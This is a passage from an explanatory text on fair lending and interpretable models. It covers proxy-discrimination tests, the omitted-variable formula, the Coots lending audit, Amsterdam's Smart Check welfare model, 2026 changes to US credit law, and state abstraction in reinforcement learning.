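However, the test can reject a feature that works equally well for everyone. Suppose two groups have 1,000 borrowers each, and in both groups 90% of high earners and 70% of low earners repay. High earners make up 80% of group A and 50% of group B. Among those who repay, 720 of 860 in group A are high earners (84%), compared with 450 of 800 in group B (56%). Income therefore fails the test because it is correlated with group even among people who repaid, although a given income implies the same risk in either group.

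Bartlett and colleagues answer that the target in lending is the cash flow that enables someone to repay, rather than repayment itself, and that income measures this almost directly. That seems right for income, but it means a feature may pass or fail depending on how broadly a court or lender defines creditworthiness, and the regression can't determine which definition is right.

The target may also be biased. One algorithm for allocating health care used the cost of patients' past care to measure how ill they were. Less had been spent on Black patients than on White patients with the same illnesses, so the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs. A test that relied on the same costs could have missed the problem. Bartlett and colleagues suggest comparing the doubtful measure with a second one. In their simulation, managers' ratings of strength averaged 8.9 points lower for women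 than for men after adjusting for muscle mass, which exposed the bias in the ratings. This works only if the second measure is unbiased.

In a very large dataset, a feature can fail the test because of a gap that is statistically significant but too small to matter. With two million simulated officers, the muscle requirement failed because of a gap of 0.13 percentage points. A lender with many customers should therefore judge the size of a gap as well as its significance. The test also examines features one at a time, and Bartlett and colleagues leave interactions between them for later work. The legal scholar Talia Gillis criticises the whole idea of judging a model by its inputs instead of its outcomes.

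### Newer tests

Some regulators have begun to ask for tests of this kind. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) describes a procedure, drawn from Colorado's insurance rules, that fits one regression without race and one with it. If a feature's weight shrinks a lot when race is added, the feature was probably acting as a proxy for race. The paper argues that New York's requirement to check insurance variables for proxies could work the same way. Another method trains a model to predict the protected attribute from all the other features. If it succeeds, the features together could act as a proxy, but the insurer's own model may not combine them that way.

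Correlation can also miss a proxy that exists only within a narrow range of a feature's values. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, divides a feature's values into regions and finds the one with the highest share of a protected group. In one artificial example, the group made up 20% of all people but 91% of those in a small region, yet the correlation between the feature and group membership was only 0.02. A linear model could make little use of that region, but a scorecard with a bin covering it could. A lender that searches its scorecard for components should therefore use the points, which reflect the bins, rather than the raw values.

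Sharma sets the threshold by the strength of evidence, B, which is how many times more common a value is among members of the group than among everyone else. If the group's share of the population is π, the test flags any region where its share is at least

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ).

With B at 19, the limit is 95% for a group that makes up half the population, 83% for a group that makes up a fifth, and 37% for a group that makes up 3%. A fixed limit of 95% would be much more lenient on proxies for small groups. For the 3% group, it would correspond to a B of about 614.

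Sharma also proposes altering a proxy instead of deleting it. A second model uses a person's other features to calculate a correction, which the lender adds to the proxy's value. In census data from California, deleting education lowered the AUC of an income model from 0.896 to 0.887. Most of the altered versions avoided more than half of that drop. Sharma works for the online lending company Upstart, which funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods.

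This remedy would make an interpretable model much harder to understand, because the corrections come from a neural network or hundreds of decision trees. The line on the scorecard would no longer represent years of schooling. Two people with the same education could get different points, and neither could work out why. Deleting the feature or replacing it with a better measure may reduce accuracy somewhat, but it keeps the scorecard readable.

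### Missing race data and the choice of thresholds

All these tests need information about the protected attribute. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) proves in formal logic that if the background knowledge doesn't mention the protected attribute, no feature meets its definition of a proxy. The two banks' zip-code trees are an example of this.

Lenders rarely know their applicants' race, so they usually estimate it from surnames and addresses. Errors in the estimates tend to hide proxies. In an example from Sharma, the estimate is 0.9 for every member of a group and 0.1 for everyone else. A region where 95% of people belong to the group then appears to have a share of

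0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86,

and passes a test with a limit of 95%. A lender can lower the limit to compensate if it knows how accurate the estimates are. But this correction assumes that the errors are unrelated to the feature under test. It fails for postcodes, because the estimate of race already uses the address, and postcodes are among the features that most need testing.

Even with perfect data, whether a feature counts as a proxy depends on the chosen thresholds. Yeom and colleagues advise against setting either of theirs much above 0.05, since an association of 0.05 already means a correlation of about 0.22. With both thresholds at 0.05, the fast search finds no proxies for race in the Chicago model. If the association threshold is lowered to 0.03, the model contains one with an influence of 0.109. In Sharma's education example, the lack of a high-school diploma was about 3.2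 times as common in one racial category as among everyone else, so education counts as a proxy if the threshold B is 3 but not if it is 19.

Lenders have little official guidance on choosing a threshold. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 people involved in fair lending and found that firms test for discrimination in widely different ways. According to Sharma's summary of the interviews, some institutions sort variables into green, yellow and red lists, and practitioners complain that regulators have given them no concrete metrics. A lender can at least record the strongest components it finds, with their features, association and influence, so that a reviewer can apply a stricter threshold without repeating the search.

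## Removing protected attributes and checking outcomes by group

Many lenders keep the protected attribute out of the model, which is simpler than searching for proxies. *The Input Fallacy*, a 2022 law review article by Gillis, gives the example of Goldman Sachs. After a complaint that its credit card had offered a man twenty times as much credit as his wife, the bank replied that its algorithms "do not know your gender". Even if that is true, it is weak evidence that the model's decisions are unrelated to gender, because removing a variable from the data doesn't remove its effect on the outcome. Features that track the missing variable take on part of its weight, as vaccination did for frailty in the flu example.

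### How deleting a variable changes the other weights

Suppose an outcome Y depends on a feature X and an attribute Z:

Y = β₁X + β₂Z + e,

where e is noise unrelated to X or Z. If someone deletes Z and fits a straight line to X alone, its slope is

b = Cov(X, Y) / Var(X).

Replacing Y with the right-hand side of the first equation gives

Cov(X, Y) = β₁Var(X) + β₂Cov(X, Z),

since the noise contributes nothing. Dividing by Var(X) produces the omitted-variable formula:

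b = β₁ + β₂δ, where δ = Cov(X, Z) / Var(X).

Here δ is the average rise in Z when X rises by one unit. If Y = 2X + 3Z and δ = 0.5, then b = 2 + 3 × 0.5 = 3.5. The effect of X itself is still 2, and the other 1.5 comes from the effect of Z.

Deleting Z leaves the weight on X unchanged only if Z has no effect of its own (β₂ = 0) or X is uncorrelated with Z (δ = 0). If several features remain, each weight shifts by β₂ times that feature's coefficient in a regression of Z on all of them. Deleting one attribute can therefore affect many lines of a scorecard while changing each weight too little to attract attention.

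A hypothetical lender has 200 past borrowers and wants to predict its loss per £100 lent. X is 1 for people who moved home in the past year and 0 for everyone else. Z is 1 for members of group B and 0 for members of group A. The true loss is Y = 2X + 3Z.

| | Group A | Group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had not moved | £0 (75 people) | £3 (25 people) | £0.75 |
| Had moved | £2 (25 people) | £5 (75 people) | £4.25 |

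Without group membership, the lender's best predictions are £0.75 for people who hadn't moved and £4.25 for those who had. The difference is the 3.5 from the formula. A reader of this model will conclude that moving home adds £3.50 to the expected loss, although it adds only £2. The model also overestimates the loss for a member of group A who has moved, predicting more than twice the true amount.

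### Training with the attribute and then neutralising it

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-Discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, propose a two-step remedy. The lender first fits the model with the protected attribute included, so that X gets only its own weight of 2. When it scores new applicants, it then gives everyone the average value of the attribute. Half the borrowers in the example belong to group B, so the formula becomes 2X + 1.5. Two applicants with the same X get the same prediction whatever their group, and X no longer stands in for Z.

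| Model | Had not moved | Had moved | Average prediction, group A | Average prediction, group B | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses group membership | £0 or £3 | £2 or £5 | £0.50 | £4.50 | 0 |
| Group membership deleted | £0.75 | £4.25 | £1.63 | £3.38 | 1.69 |
| Neutralised | £1.50 | £3.50 | £2.00 | £3.00 | 2.25 |

Neutralising narrows the gap between the groups' average predictions from £1.75 to £1.00, but it reduces accuracy somewhat and makes the average error within each group larger. The true average loss for group B is £4.50. The average prediction for that group is about £1.12 too low in the model without group membership and £1.50 too low in the neutralised model. Neutralising corrects the weight on X, which is a different aim from making predictions correct for each group, and a lender has to choose between them.

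Rich Caruana, who led the pneumonia study, similarly recommends training an additive model with the sensitive variable included, looking at the variable's curve, and only then removing it, as an expert could do with asthma. Removing the curve and adding its average height to the model's starting value is the same as Pope and Sydnor's second step.

The remedy works fully only if the attribute's effect adds to those of the other features. Suppose recent moves predict losses in group A but not in group B, perhaps because members of group B more often move for seasonal work. Then no single weight on X is right for both groups, and a compromise between the two correct weights is wrong for both. The remedy also requires data in which the effects of X and Z can be separated. If nearly everyone who moved belonged to group B, the fitted weights would be as arbitrary as those on two credit agencies'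 almost identical counts of late payments.

There are also legal obstacles. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) explain in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* that US law bars lenders from collecting applicants' protected characteristics for loans other than mortgages, so most lenders have no direct record of them to train on. Fair-lending law also forbids *disparate treatment*, meaning decisions that deliberately depend on a protected attribute, such as using race or sex to score an applicant. A neutralised model is harder to classify because the applicant's own race has no effect on the score, but the race of past borrowers helped to set the weights. A cautious lender may well avoid using such a model rather than risk becoming the legal test case.

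Age is a partial exception. According to Gillis, Regulation B allows a statistically sound scoring system to use age if applicants aged 62 or over do at least as well as younger ones. Gillis doubts that a lender using machine learning could ever show this, because nobody assigns the weights in advance. This should be much easier to show with a scorecard, since the lender can compare the points for the age bins above and below 62.

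### Gillis's case for testing outcomes

Gillis uses the term "input fallacy" for the belief that regulators can make an algorithm fair by controlling its inputs. The article criticises three approaches based on this belief. The first excludes protected attributes, as Goldman Sachs did. The second also excludes proxies, which are hard to define and identify. The third allows only features from an approved list, which tends to consist of traditional credit data and so continues to shut out people without a formal credit history.

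To illustrate the argument, Gillis simulated a mortgage lender using the Boston Fed HMDA dataset, which contains real mortgage applications with more than 40 variables each. Gillis trained models on 2,000 applicants and tested them on another 2,000. One model was a random forest, and another used lasso, the method behind the child-welfare model. The main simulated lender did not use race, yet it predicted higher default risks for minority applicants than for White ones.

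Other variables in the same data could predict an applicant's age and marital status. They also predicted race better than zip codes did, so removing zip codes would still leave information about race in the data. In one simulated example, letting the algorithm use race narrowed the gap in prices, because the same fact about an applicant can mean different things in different groups.

Gillis also compared the forest with a linear regression on four variables: housing costs relative to income, total debt payments relative to income, the length of the loan, and whether its interest rate was fixed. The forest's predictions were more spread out, so a lender that used them would charge a wider range of prices. That wider range can increase gaps between groups even if every extra feature is accurate. It can also help people whom lenders used to reject, if better estimates let a lender offer them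 a loan at a higher price.

Whether adding features widens or narrows a gap between groups depends partly on what is wrong with the features. Gillis distinguishes *biased-world* inputs, which accurately record the results of past disadvantage, from *biased-measurement* inputs, which record a person's situation inaccurately. If discrimination lowers women's wages, income is a biased-world input. A credit score that counts mortgage payments but ignores rent is a biased-measurement input, because it misses evidence that many minority borrowers pay on time. Adding more biased-world features can widen a gap, while adding rent payments can narrow one. Gillis reports that the CFPB found one algorithmic lender's model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model, at interest rates 16% lower on average.

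The simulation is weak evidence about real borrowers because the dataset didn't record who defaulted. Gillis instead modelled which applications lenders had rejected, then scaled the result to match public default rates, so the simulated defaults reflect lenders' past judgements. Gillis warns against reading them as real-world observations, but the simulation does demonstrate that features can reveal race and that removing race can widen a gap.

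Gillis wants regulators to run a lender's pricing rule on a standard set of hypothetical borrowers and examine the prices, instead of inspecting the inputs. They would check whether people in similar situations got similar prices, and whether the rule widened or narrowed gaps between groups compared with a baseline such as the lender's previous method. Because the borrowers are hypothetical, a regulator could do this before the lender used the rule on anyone.

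Supporters of input scrutiny can fairly reply that a regulator comparing people in similar situations must first decide which facts make their situations similar. Two applicants might have the same income and debts but have attended colleges with different default rates. Earnest's scorecard treated them correctly if the college counts as part of their situation, and unequally if it doesn't. Prices can't settle that question, so someone has to judge whether the feature measures creditworthiness. The Input Accountability Test is an attempt to make that judgment. A lender also can't tell from a gap in prices which line of the scorecard to change.

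Gillis's argument that inspecting inputs is hopeless applies best to models with hundreds or thousands of features. A reviewer can question every line of a ten-line scorecard and search it for proxies in under a second. But the other half of the argument still applies to short scorecards, since the variables that revealed race in the simulation were ordinary ones that a scorecard might use. In practice, inspecting inputs and testing outcomes catch different faults. Robert Bartlett, who co-wrote the Input Accountability Test, also worked on the best recent example of an outcome test.

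### An audit of about 80,000 loans

That example is the audit by Coots and colleagues, first released in 2025 and revised in 2026. A large American online lending platform gave them records of 79,251 three-year personal loans from 2019. The data included each borrower's monthly repayments and every feature the platform's model used. Software made all the decisions, without using race or sex. To compare groups, the platform estimated race from surnames and addresses, and sex from first names.

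The audit compares the profit on loans to different groups. Riskier borrowers should pay higher interest rates, so if a lender estimates risk correctly, loans to each group should earn about the same return. Coots and colleagues calculated each group's annual internal rate of return, which is the interest rate at which the present value of the group's repayments equals the amount the platform lent. A group with a lower return than the others has, on average, paid too little interest for its risk.

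| Group | Annual return |
|---|---|
| White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Black borrowers | 7.7% |
| Men | 8.3% |
| Women | 9.1% |

Black borrowers and men had therefore received relatively cheap loans, and women relatively expensive ones.

Comparing default rates would be easier but could mislead. Suppose a lender knows each applicant's exact risk of default and approves everyone below 10%. If the approved members of one group mostly have risks near 2% and those of another near 8%, the second group will default far more often even though the lender applied the same cutoff to everyone. Comparing returns avoids most of this problem because the price of a loan is supposed to make up for its risk.

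Coots and colleagues tested two innocent explanations for the lower returns on loans to Black borrowers and men, and found evidence against both. The first was that these groups were safer to lend to, since the platform deliberately aimed for higher returns on riskier loans. But its target returns for Black borrowers and men were among the highest, and it lost a larger share of the money it lent them. The second was that Black borrowers and men were better at shopping around and accepted only good offers. The same gaps appeared when the team estimated what would have happened if everyone had accepted the first loan they requested.

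Coots and colleagues then looked for errors in the risk estimates. The platform withheld its own scores, so they trained two XGBoost models on its features, one without race and sex and one with them. The AUC was 0.665 without race and sex and 0.667 with them, and the margins of error overlapped almost completely. A lender comparing the models by AUC would have no reason to think that anything was missing.

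The models differed in their *calibration*, the agreement between predicted risk and the observed default rate. Without race and sex, predictions were about right for White, Asian and Hispanic borrowers but clearly too low for Black borrowers. They were about right for men and slightly too high for women. The predictions of the model that used race and sex matched the observed rates in every group.

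AUC barely changes when a model makes errors of this kind. Suppose a group makes up a tenth of both the defaulters and the repayers. AUC compares pairs of one defaulter and one repayer, and only 18% of these pairs contain one person from the group and one from outside it. If a lender raises the predicted risk of everyone in the group by the same amount, the order within the other 82% of pairs stays the same. Even among the 18%, the order changes only if the two scores were close, and some of those changes make the ranking worse.

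Checking calibration by group is simple if the lender knows or can estimate group membership. The lender takes borrowers with similar predictions and compares each group's predicted risk with its default rate. Suppose a scorecard predicts a 10% risk for 1,000 borrowers and 100 of them default. If 81 of the defaults are among 900 members of group A and 19 are among 100 members of group B, the prediction is exactly right overall, but the default rate is 9% in group A and 19% in group B. If group B's real risk were 10%, the default rate in a sample of 100 would have a standard error of 3 percentage points, so the 9-point gap between group B's default rate and the prediction is unlikely to be chance.

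The miscalibrated models in the audit were the researchers' reconstructions, and the platform's own model may have behaved differently. Coots and colleagues partly address this by using interest rates, which should rise with the platform's own estimate of risk. At any given rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers and women less often than men, consistent with the reconstructions. The race data were estimates, which may have made the gaps look smaller than they were. The test also examines prices rather than refusals, so a lender that turned away minority applicants at random would still pass if it priced the remaining loans correctly.

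Neither reconstruction was a readable model, but a scorecard built from the same features would probably have similar errors, because it would lack the same information. Coots and colleagues suggest the missing information might be access to help from family and friends in a financial emergency, though they don't test this.

Correcting the errors with the model that used race and sex would have lowered the approval rate by 3 percentage points for Black borrowers and 0.5 points for men, and raised it by 1.5 points for women. Average interest rates would have risen by 0.8 points for Black borrowers and 0.3 points for men. The law would forbid a lender to use such a model in any case. Deleting a protected attribute does not always hurt the group that the law most aims to protect, and here it made loans to Black borrowers cheaper. If fairness means equal prices for equal risk, making the loans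 fairer would have meant charging Black borrowers more.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam built Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation. As precautions, the city made the model readable, limited it to a short list of features, left out the protected attributes, and tested the results by group before and during live use. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the project, drawing on its code, its documents and tests that the city ran for the newsroom.

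The model was an explainable boosting machine with 15 features, none of which explicitly recorded gender, race or other protected characteristics. If an application scored above 0.56, the city sent it to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home.

In its first test, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reviewed the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The city's caseworkers had different biases. They wrongly investigated women more often than men, and seemed to wrongly investigate non-Dutch applicants less often than Dutch ones.

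Whether a model looks biased, and against whom, depends on the measure. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share: wrongly flagged people as a share of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate: share flagged among people who did not merit investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
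| False discovery rate: share of flagged people who did not merit investigation | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures but harsher on Dutch applicants on the last, since a larger share of the Dutch people it flagged had done nothing to merit investigation. The measures conflict because reviewers considered a larger share of the non-Dutch applications worth investigating. The figures imply about 60%, compared with 47% of the Dutch applications.

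If p is the share of a group that merits investigation and c is the share of those cases that the model flags, then

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × FDR / (1 − FDR) × c,

where FDR is the false discovery rate. For non-Dutch applicants this is 1.48 × 0.50 × 0.59, or 44%. For Dutch applicants it is 0.89 × 0.66 × 0.44, or 26%. If two groups have different values of p, an imperfect model with the same FDR and the same c in both must have different false positive rates. Lighthouse Reports goes further and says that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another. The formula doesn't support that, because a more accurate model could narrow several gaps at once, though it couldn't close them all without becoming perfect.

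The city chose to equalise the false positive share because needless investigations were the harm that concerned it most. It *reweighted* the training data, counting some past cases more heavily than others. Among the cases labelled worth investigating, it gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones. Among the other cases, it did the reverse.

In a hypothetical training set, staff labelled 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 45 of 100 Western ones as worth investigating. Weighting each of the 60 by 0.875 and each of the 45 by about 1.17 brings both groups to 52.5, and weighting the remaining cases brings them to 47.5 in each group. Nationality then no longer predicts the label in the weighted data. A feature that had helped only because it tracked nationality no longer helps, so the fitting method flattens its curve, though the list of features stays the same.

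On the earlier applications, reweighting almost closed the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities. But the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially, and so did the disadvantage for full-time parents, who already had a higher false positive rate than other people.

The city then used the reweighted model on all new applications from June to August 2023. This time women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch ones. The city had hoped for fewer investigations with a higher success rate, but the number of investigations rose and they were about as likely as before to find something wrong. It shelved the project in November 2023.

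### Which part of Smart Check failed

The original model did not include nationality as a feature, so it must have flagged non-Dutch applicants more often because their values on its 15 features differed from those of Dutch applicants. Some of these features, alone or together, were associated with nationality, as the designers had known they might be.

Whether a flag was wrong depends on the labels, not the features. The model learned from staff's past judgements about which cases were worth investigating, and the city admitted that these judgements were open to interpretation. If caseworkers had been quicker to suspect foreigners, the model would have learned to copy them through whatever features tracked nationality. Experts also judged which flags in the later tests were mistakes, so a change in their standards could look like a change in the model.

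The training sample created a separate problem. It consisted of past investigations, and more than half were labeled "investigation worthy", while the city's staff normally flagged only about 7% of recipients. A model trained on such a sample will give scores that are too high for the general population, so with a threshold of 0.56 it flags too many people. Lighthouse Reports points out that the city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold, but says the reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

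The city appears to have run the same reweighted model in the pilot as in its earlier test. If so, the features and curves alone can't explain the reversal. Either something outside the model differed, such as the mix of applicants or the investigators' standards, or the groups were small enough for chance to matter. Nobody has established which. The analysis is also limited because privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, and the city could not fully reproduce its earlier results.

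Anyone with the model could have plotted all 15 curves before the pilot, but the curves don't show how applicants of each nationality are distributed along them or what investigators will decide in future cases. The first group comparison caught a real problem, but passing the second didn't guarantee that the model would pass again with new applicants. A city or lender therefore has to repeat the comparison after launch and whenever it changes the model or the way staff label cases.

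### The present status of disparate impact in US credit law

Disparate-impact claims have been the main source of legal pressure on US lenders to make such comparisons. Until July 2026, Regulation B allowed these claims under an "effects test", unless the practice met a legitimate business need that the lender couldn't reasonably meet in a less harmful way. Coots and colleagues wrote that price gaps like those in their audit could violate this rule.

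The regulation now states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for the effects test. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026), an analysis by the consumer advocacy group that represents some of the rule's challengers, sets out the old and new wording. Neutral features still violate the federal rule if they are proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people by protected characteristic. Under that wording, Earnest's use of college default rates would violate the rule only if someone could prove intent. A lender that knowingly keeps a strong proxy may find it harder to deny intent, which could discourage some lenders from looking for proxies.

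In its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the CFPB argues that the Act lacks the kind of language about effects that courts have relied on in other discrimination laws. Regulators had inferred the effects test from congressional reports of the 1970s. NCLC replies that Congress amended the Act several times without objecting to fifty years of that interpretation. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the question. *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office, reports that the CFPB acknowledged that some consumers may face weaker legal protection or greater barriers to credit.

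Two lawsuits seek to overturn the change. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others filed the first in Washington, DC, in May 2026. The second, the October suit that Rouzer describes, is before a federal court in Massachusetts. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog, the Washington plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments run until January 12, 2027. The rule therefore remains in force as of December 2026. The blog predicts appeals, probably as far as the Supreme Court.

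Mortgages are different because the Fair Housing Act also covers them, and in 2015 the Supreme Court held that this Act does allow disparate-impact claims. In January 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed to repeal its regulations on such claims, which date from a 2013 rule summarised in HUD (2026). The repeal would not overturn the Court's ruling.

State law can also apply to any kind of loan. In September 2026, 14 state attorneys general announced that they would continue to enforce civil rights protections, including in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). New Jersey has adopted a disparate-impact rule, and the Mortgage Bankers Association has sued to block it, arguing that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices, which federal law bars (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers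 Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The fintech audit found the same conflict, since the correction that equalised errors between groups required the model to use race and sex.

A company that makes personal loans in a state without such a law now has little legal reason to check its scorecard's errors by group. It still has a commercial reason, because the platform in the audit earned 0.6 to 1.1 percentage points less on loans to Black borrowers than on loans to other racial groups, and charged women more than their risk justified.

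## Choosing state variables for a reinforcement-learning agent

The lending and welfare models each made one prediction about a person. *Reinforcement learning* trains an *agent*, a program that makes a long series of decisions and learns from the results. Someone still has to choose the agent's features, and a missing feature can do more harm than on a scorecard, because one bad action can leave the agent in a worse position for all later actions.

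### States, actions and rewards

At each step the agent receives a *state*, a description of its current situation, and chooses an *action*. It then receives a *reward*, a number that measures how good the immediate result was, and a new state. In Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, a state is a set of features, which for a robot might be its position and battery level. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each state. The agent tries to learn a policy that maximises its *return*,

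r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where each r is the reward at one step. The *discount factor* γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 if it comes one step later and about 0.35 if it comes ten steps later. If no reward is above 1, the return can't exceed 1 / (1 − γ), which is 10.

The *action value* Q(s, a) is the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Q* is the action value if the agent makes the best possible choices after that. An agent that knew Q* could act optimally by always picking the action with the highest Q* in its current state.

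The standard theory assumes that the current state and action contain everything that helps to predict the next state and reward. This is the *Markov property*, and whether it holds depends on the features.

An agent that uses a *state abstraction* φ receives only φ(s), which is the same for all the states that φ merges. Its policy corresponds to f in f(φ(x)). *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a doctoral thesis, gives the example of a wide hallway with an exit at the far end. Only the distance along the hallway matters, so φ can drop the agent's sideways position. If the hallway is ten squares long and four wide, this reduces 40 states to ten without worsening the agent's performance.

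### Five kinds of state abstraction

In 2006, Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman sorted state abstractions into five kinds by what two states must have in common before the abstraction may merge them. Each kind in the table allows every merger that the kinds above it allow.

| What the abstraction preserves | Merged states must have the same | What it can discard |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Reward for every action, and chance of moving to each merged group of states | Details that never affect rewards or later states |
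| Values under every policy | Value of every action, whatever policy the agent follows afterwards | How the rewards come about |
| Best values (Q*) | Value of every action if the agent then chooses perfectly | What would happen if the agent later chose badly |
| Best action and its value | Best action, and the return it leads to | How bad the other actions are |
| Best action only | Best action | How much is at stake |

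Suppose a hypothetical hospital delivery robot has two actions, waiting and driving on. The table gives Q* in four states.

| State | Value of waiting | Value of driving on |
|---|---|---|
| Person ahead | 6 | 0 |
| Lift doors closed | 6 | 0 |
| Wet floor ahead | 6 | 4 |
| Queue at the pharmacy | 3 | 1 |

Waiting is the best action in all four states, so an abstraction that preserves only the best action can merge them all. One that also preserves the value of that action must keep the pharmacy queue separate. One that preserves Q* can merge only the person and the lift. An abstraction that preserves the model must separate these two as well, because the robot ends up further along the corridor after waiting for the person and on another floor after waiting for the lift.

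If a designer merges all four states into "path blocked", the robot still performs perfectly, waiting whenever it should. But its policy will contain only the rule "if the path is blocked, wait", so a reader can't tell whether the robot stopped for a person or a queue, or whether driving on would have caused an injury or a short delay. The reason for waiting may also matter later. If the hospital fits the robot with a horn, sounding it might be right for a person but pointless for a lift, and the robot couldn't distinguish between them.

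Preserving more of the values reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. An abstraction that keeps Q* exactly can still merge the person with the lift. One that preserves the model, the strictest of the five kinds, must separate two states only if their rewards or later states differ. If the designer set the same penalty for hitting a person as for hitting a trolley, and the robot ended up in the same place either way, even this abstraction could merge people with trolleys.

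An agent that plans using the merged states will also act optimally in the full environment with every kind of abstraction except the last, which preserves only the best action. Walsh, Li and Littman warn in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* that planning can fail with that kind. Suppose the robot reaches a junction where the left corridor leads to the wet floor, worth 6, and the right one leads to the pharmacy queue, worth 3. After the merger, both corridors lead to the same state, so the robot has no reason to go left. It will correctly wait in either place, but it may have taken the wrong corridor.

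Walsh and colleagues also use a small grid world to show that an abstraction needs fewer features when it has less to preserve. Each state has four features: horizontal position, vertical position, colour and a counter. One action raises the colour, at a cost that grows with the colour's current value, and another raises the counter at a fixed cost. An abstraction that preserves Q* has to keep the colour and both positions. If it preserves only the best action and its value, it can drop the colour, which affects only how costly a pointless action would be. If it preserves just the best action, the horizontal position is enough, but an agent that plans with that feature alone can end up with a worse policy. Someone who reads the policy based on the two positions could learn exactly how the agent moves, but not that changing the colour is costly.

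### Merged states and hidden history

Merging states can also break the Markov property. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026) gives an example of a deterministic environment with five states (1, 2a, 2b, 3 and 4) and two actions (a and b). From state 1, action a leads to 2a and action b leads to 2b. Action a then leads from 2a to state 3 with a reward of 0, and from 2b to state 4 with a reward of 1.

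If an abstraction merges 2a and 2b into a single state 2, the result of taking action a there depends on the agent's previous action:

P(next state is 3 | state 2, action a, previous action a) = 1

P(next state is 3 | state 2, action a, previous action b) = 0.

A person who sees only the merged states will see the same action in the same state sometimes earn 1 and sometimes 0, and will probably attribute the difference to chance. Suppose the agent chose b in state 1 on 80% of past runs. Action a in state 2 then appears to earn 0.8 on average. If the agent later chooses b on only 20% of runs, the same action appears to earn 0.2, although the environment hasn't changed. Similarly, the apparent risk from asthma in the pneumonia records depended on how hospitals had treated asthmatic patients.

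Designers usually fix this by adding a feature that contains the missing history, such as the previous action. According to *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, adding the last few steps to the state can typically restore the Markov property. In the video game Pong, one frame shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, so a designer can add the ball's velocity, computed from two frames. But each added feature makes the vocabulary longer, and nobody can tell from the policy alone whether the designer has added enough.

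### How much reward a merger can cost

Two states rarely have exactly equal action values, so in practice a designer merges states whose values are close. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, analyse abstractions that merge states s₁ and s₂ only if

|Q*(s₁, a) − Q*(s₂, a)| ≤ ε for every action a.

They prove that if an agent uses the best policy for the merged states, its loss of return from any starting state is at most

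2ε / (1 − γ)².

The proof adds up errors over time. Merging can introduce an error of up to ε at each step, and later errors count for less, so the agent's action values are off by at most

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε / (1 − γ).

The agent can choose wrongly if it overestimates the value of a bad action and underestimates that of the best one. Each estimate can be off by up to ε / (1 − γ), so one wrong choice loses at most 2ε / (1 − γ) in value. The agent might make such a mistake at every step, so the total discounted loss is at most 2ε / (1 − γ)².

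Suppose γ = 0.9 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the largest possible return is 10. At ε = 0.01, the agent can lose at most 2, which is a useful guarantee. At ε = 0.1, the bound is 20, which is useless because no agent could lose more than 10. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is empty once the bound reaches 1 / (1 − γ), which for rewards in this range happens when ε reaches (1 − γ) / 2, or 0.05 here. With γ = 0.99, the return can be as high as 100, but the guarantee is already empty at ε = 0.005. The further ahead an agent has to plan, the closer its merged states must be for the bound to rule out any possible loss.

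The formula describes the worst case, and actual losses can be much smaller. Abel and colleagues merged states in five small test problems with γ = 0.95. In a chain of ten states, merging did not reduce performance. In a taxi problem, performance held until ε reached about 0.025, which is also where the bound stops ruling out any loss. It then fell sharply, because the agent could succeed only by delivering its passengers and merging had removed information it needed to do so. In a randomly generated environment with many good policies, performance fell gradually. These tests show how much merging is possible, but they don't give designers a practical method, because the team solved each problem first and used the known action values to decide what to merge.

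### Selecting concepts by decision relevance

In these tests, a merged group could be any collection of states with similar values, even one that nobody could describe. An interpretable agent needs groups that people can name. One way to get them is to use *concepts* as features, which are human-named properties such as "the ball is above the paddle". A concept-based agent has a *concept predictor* that turns the raw state, often a screen image, into answers to yes-or-no questions. Its policy then chooses an action from those answers alone.

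Designers usually pick a set of concepts by hand, train an agent, check its score and try again. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026) automate the choice in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, Decision-Relevant Selection (DRS), picks at most k concepts from a longer list.

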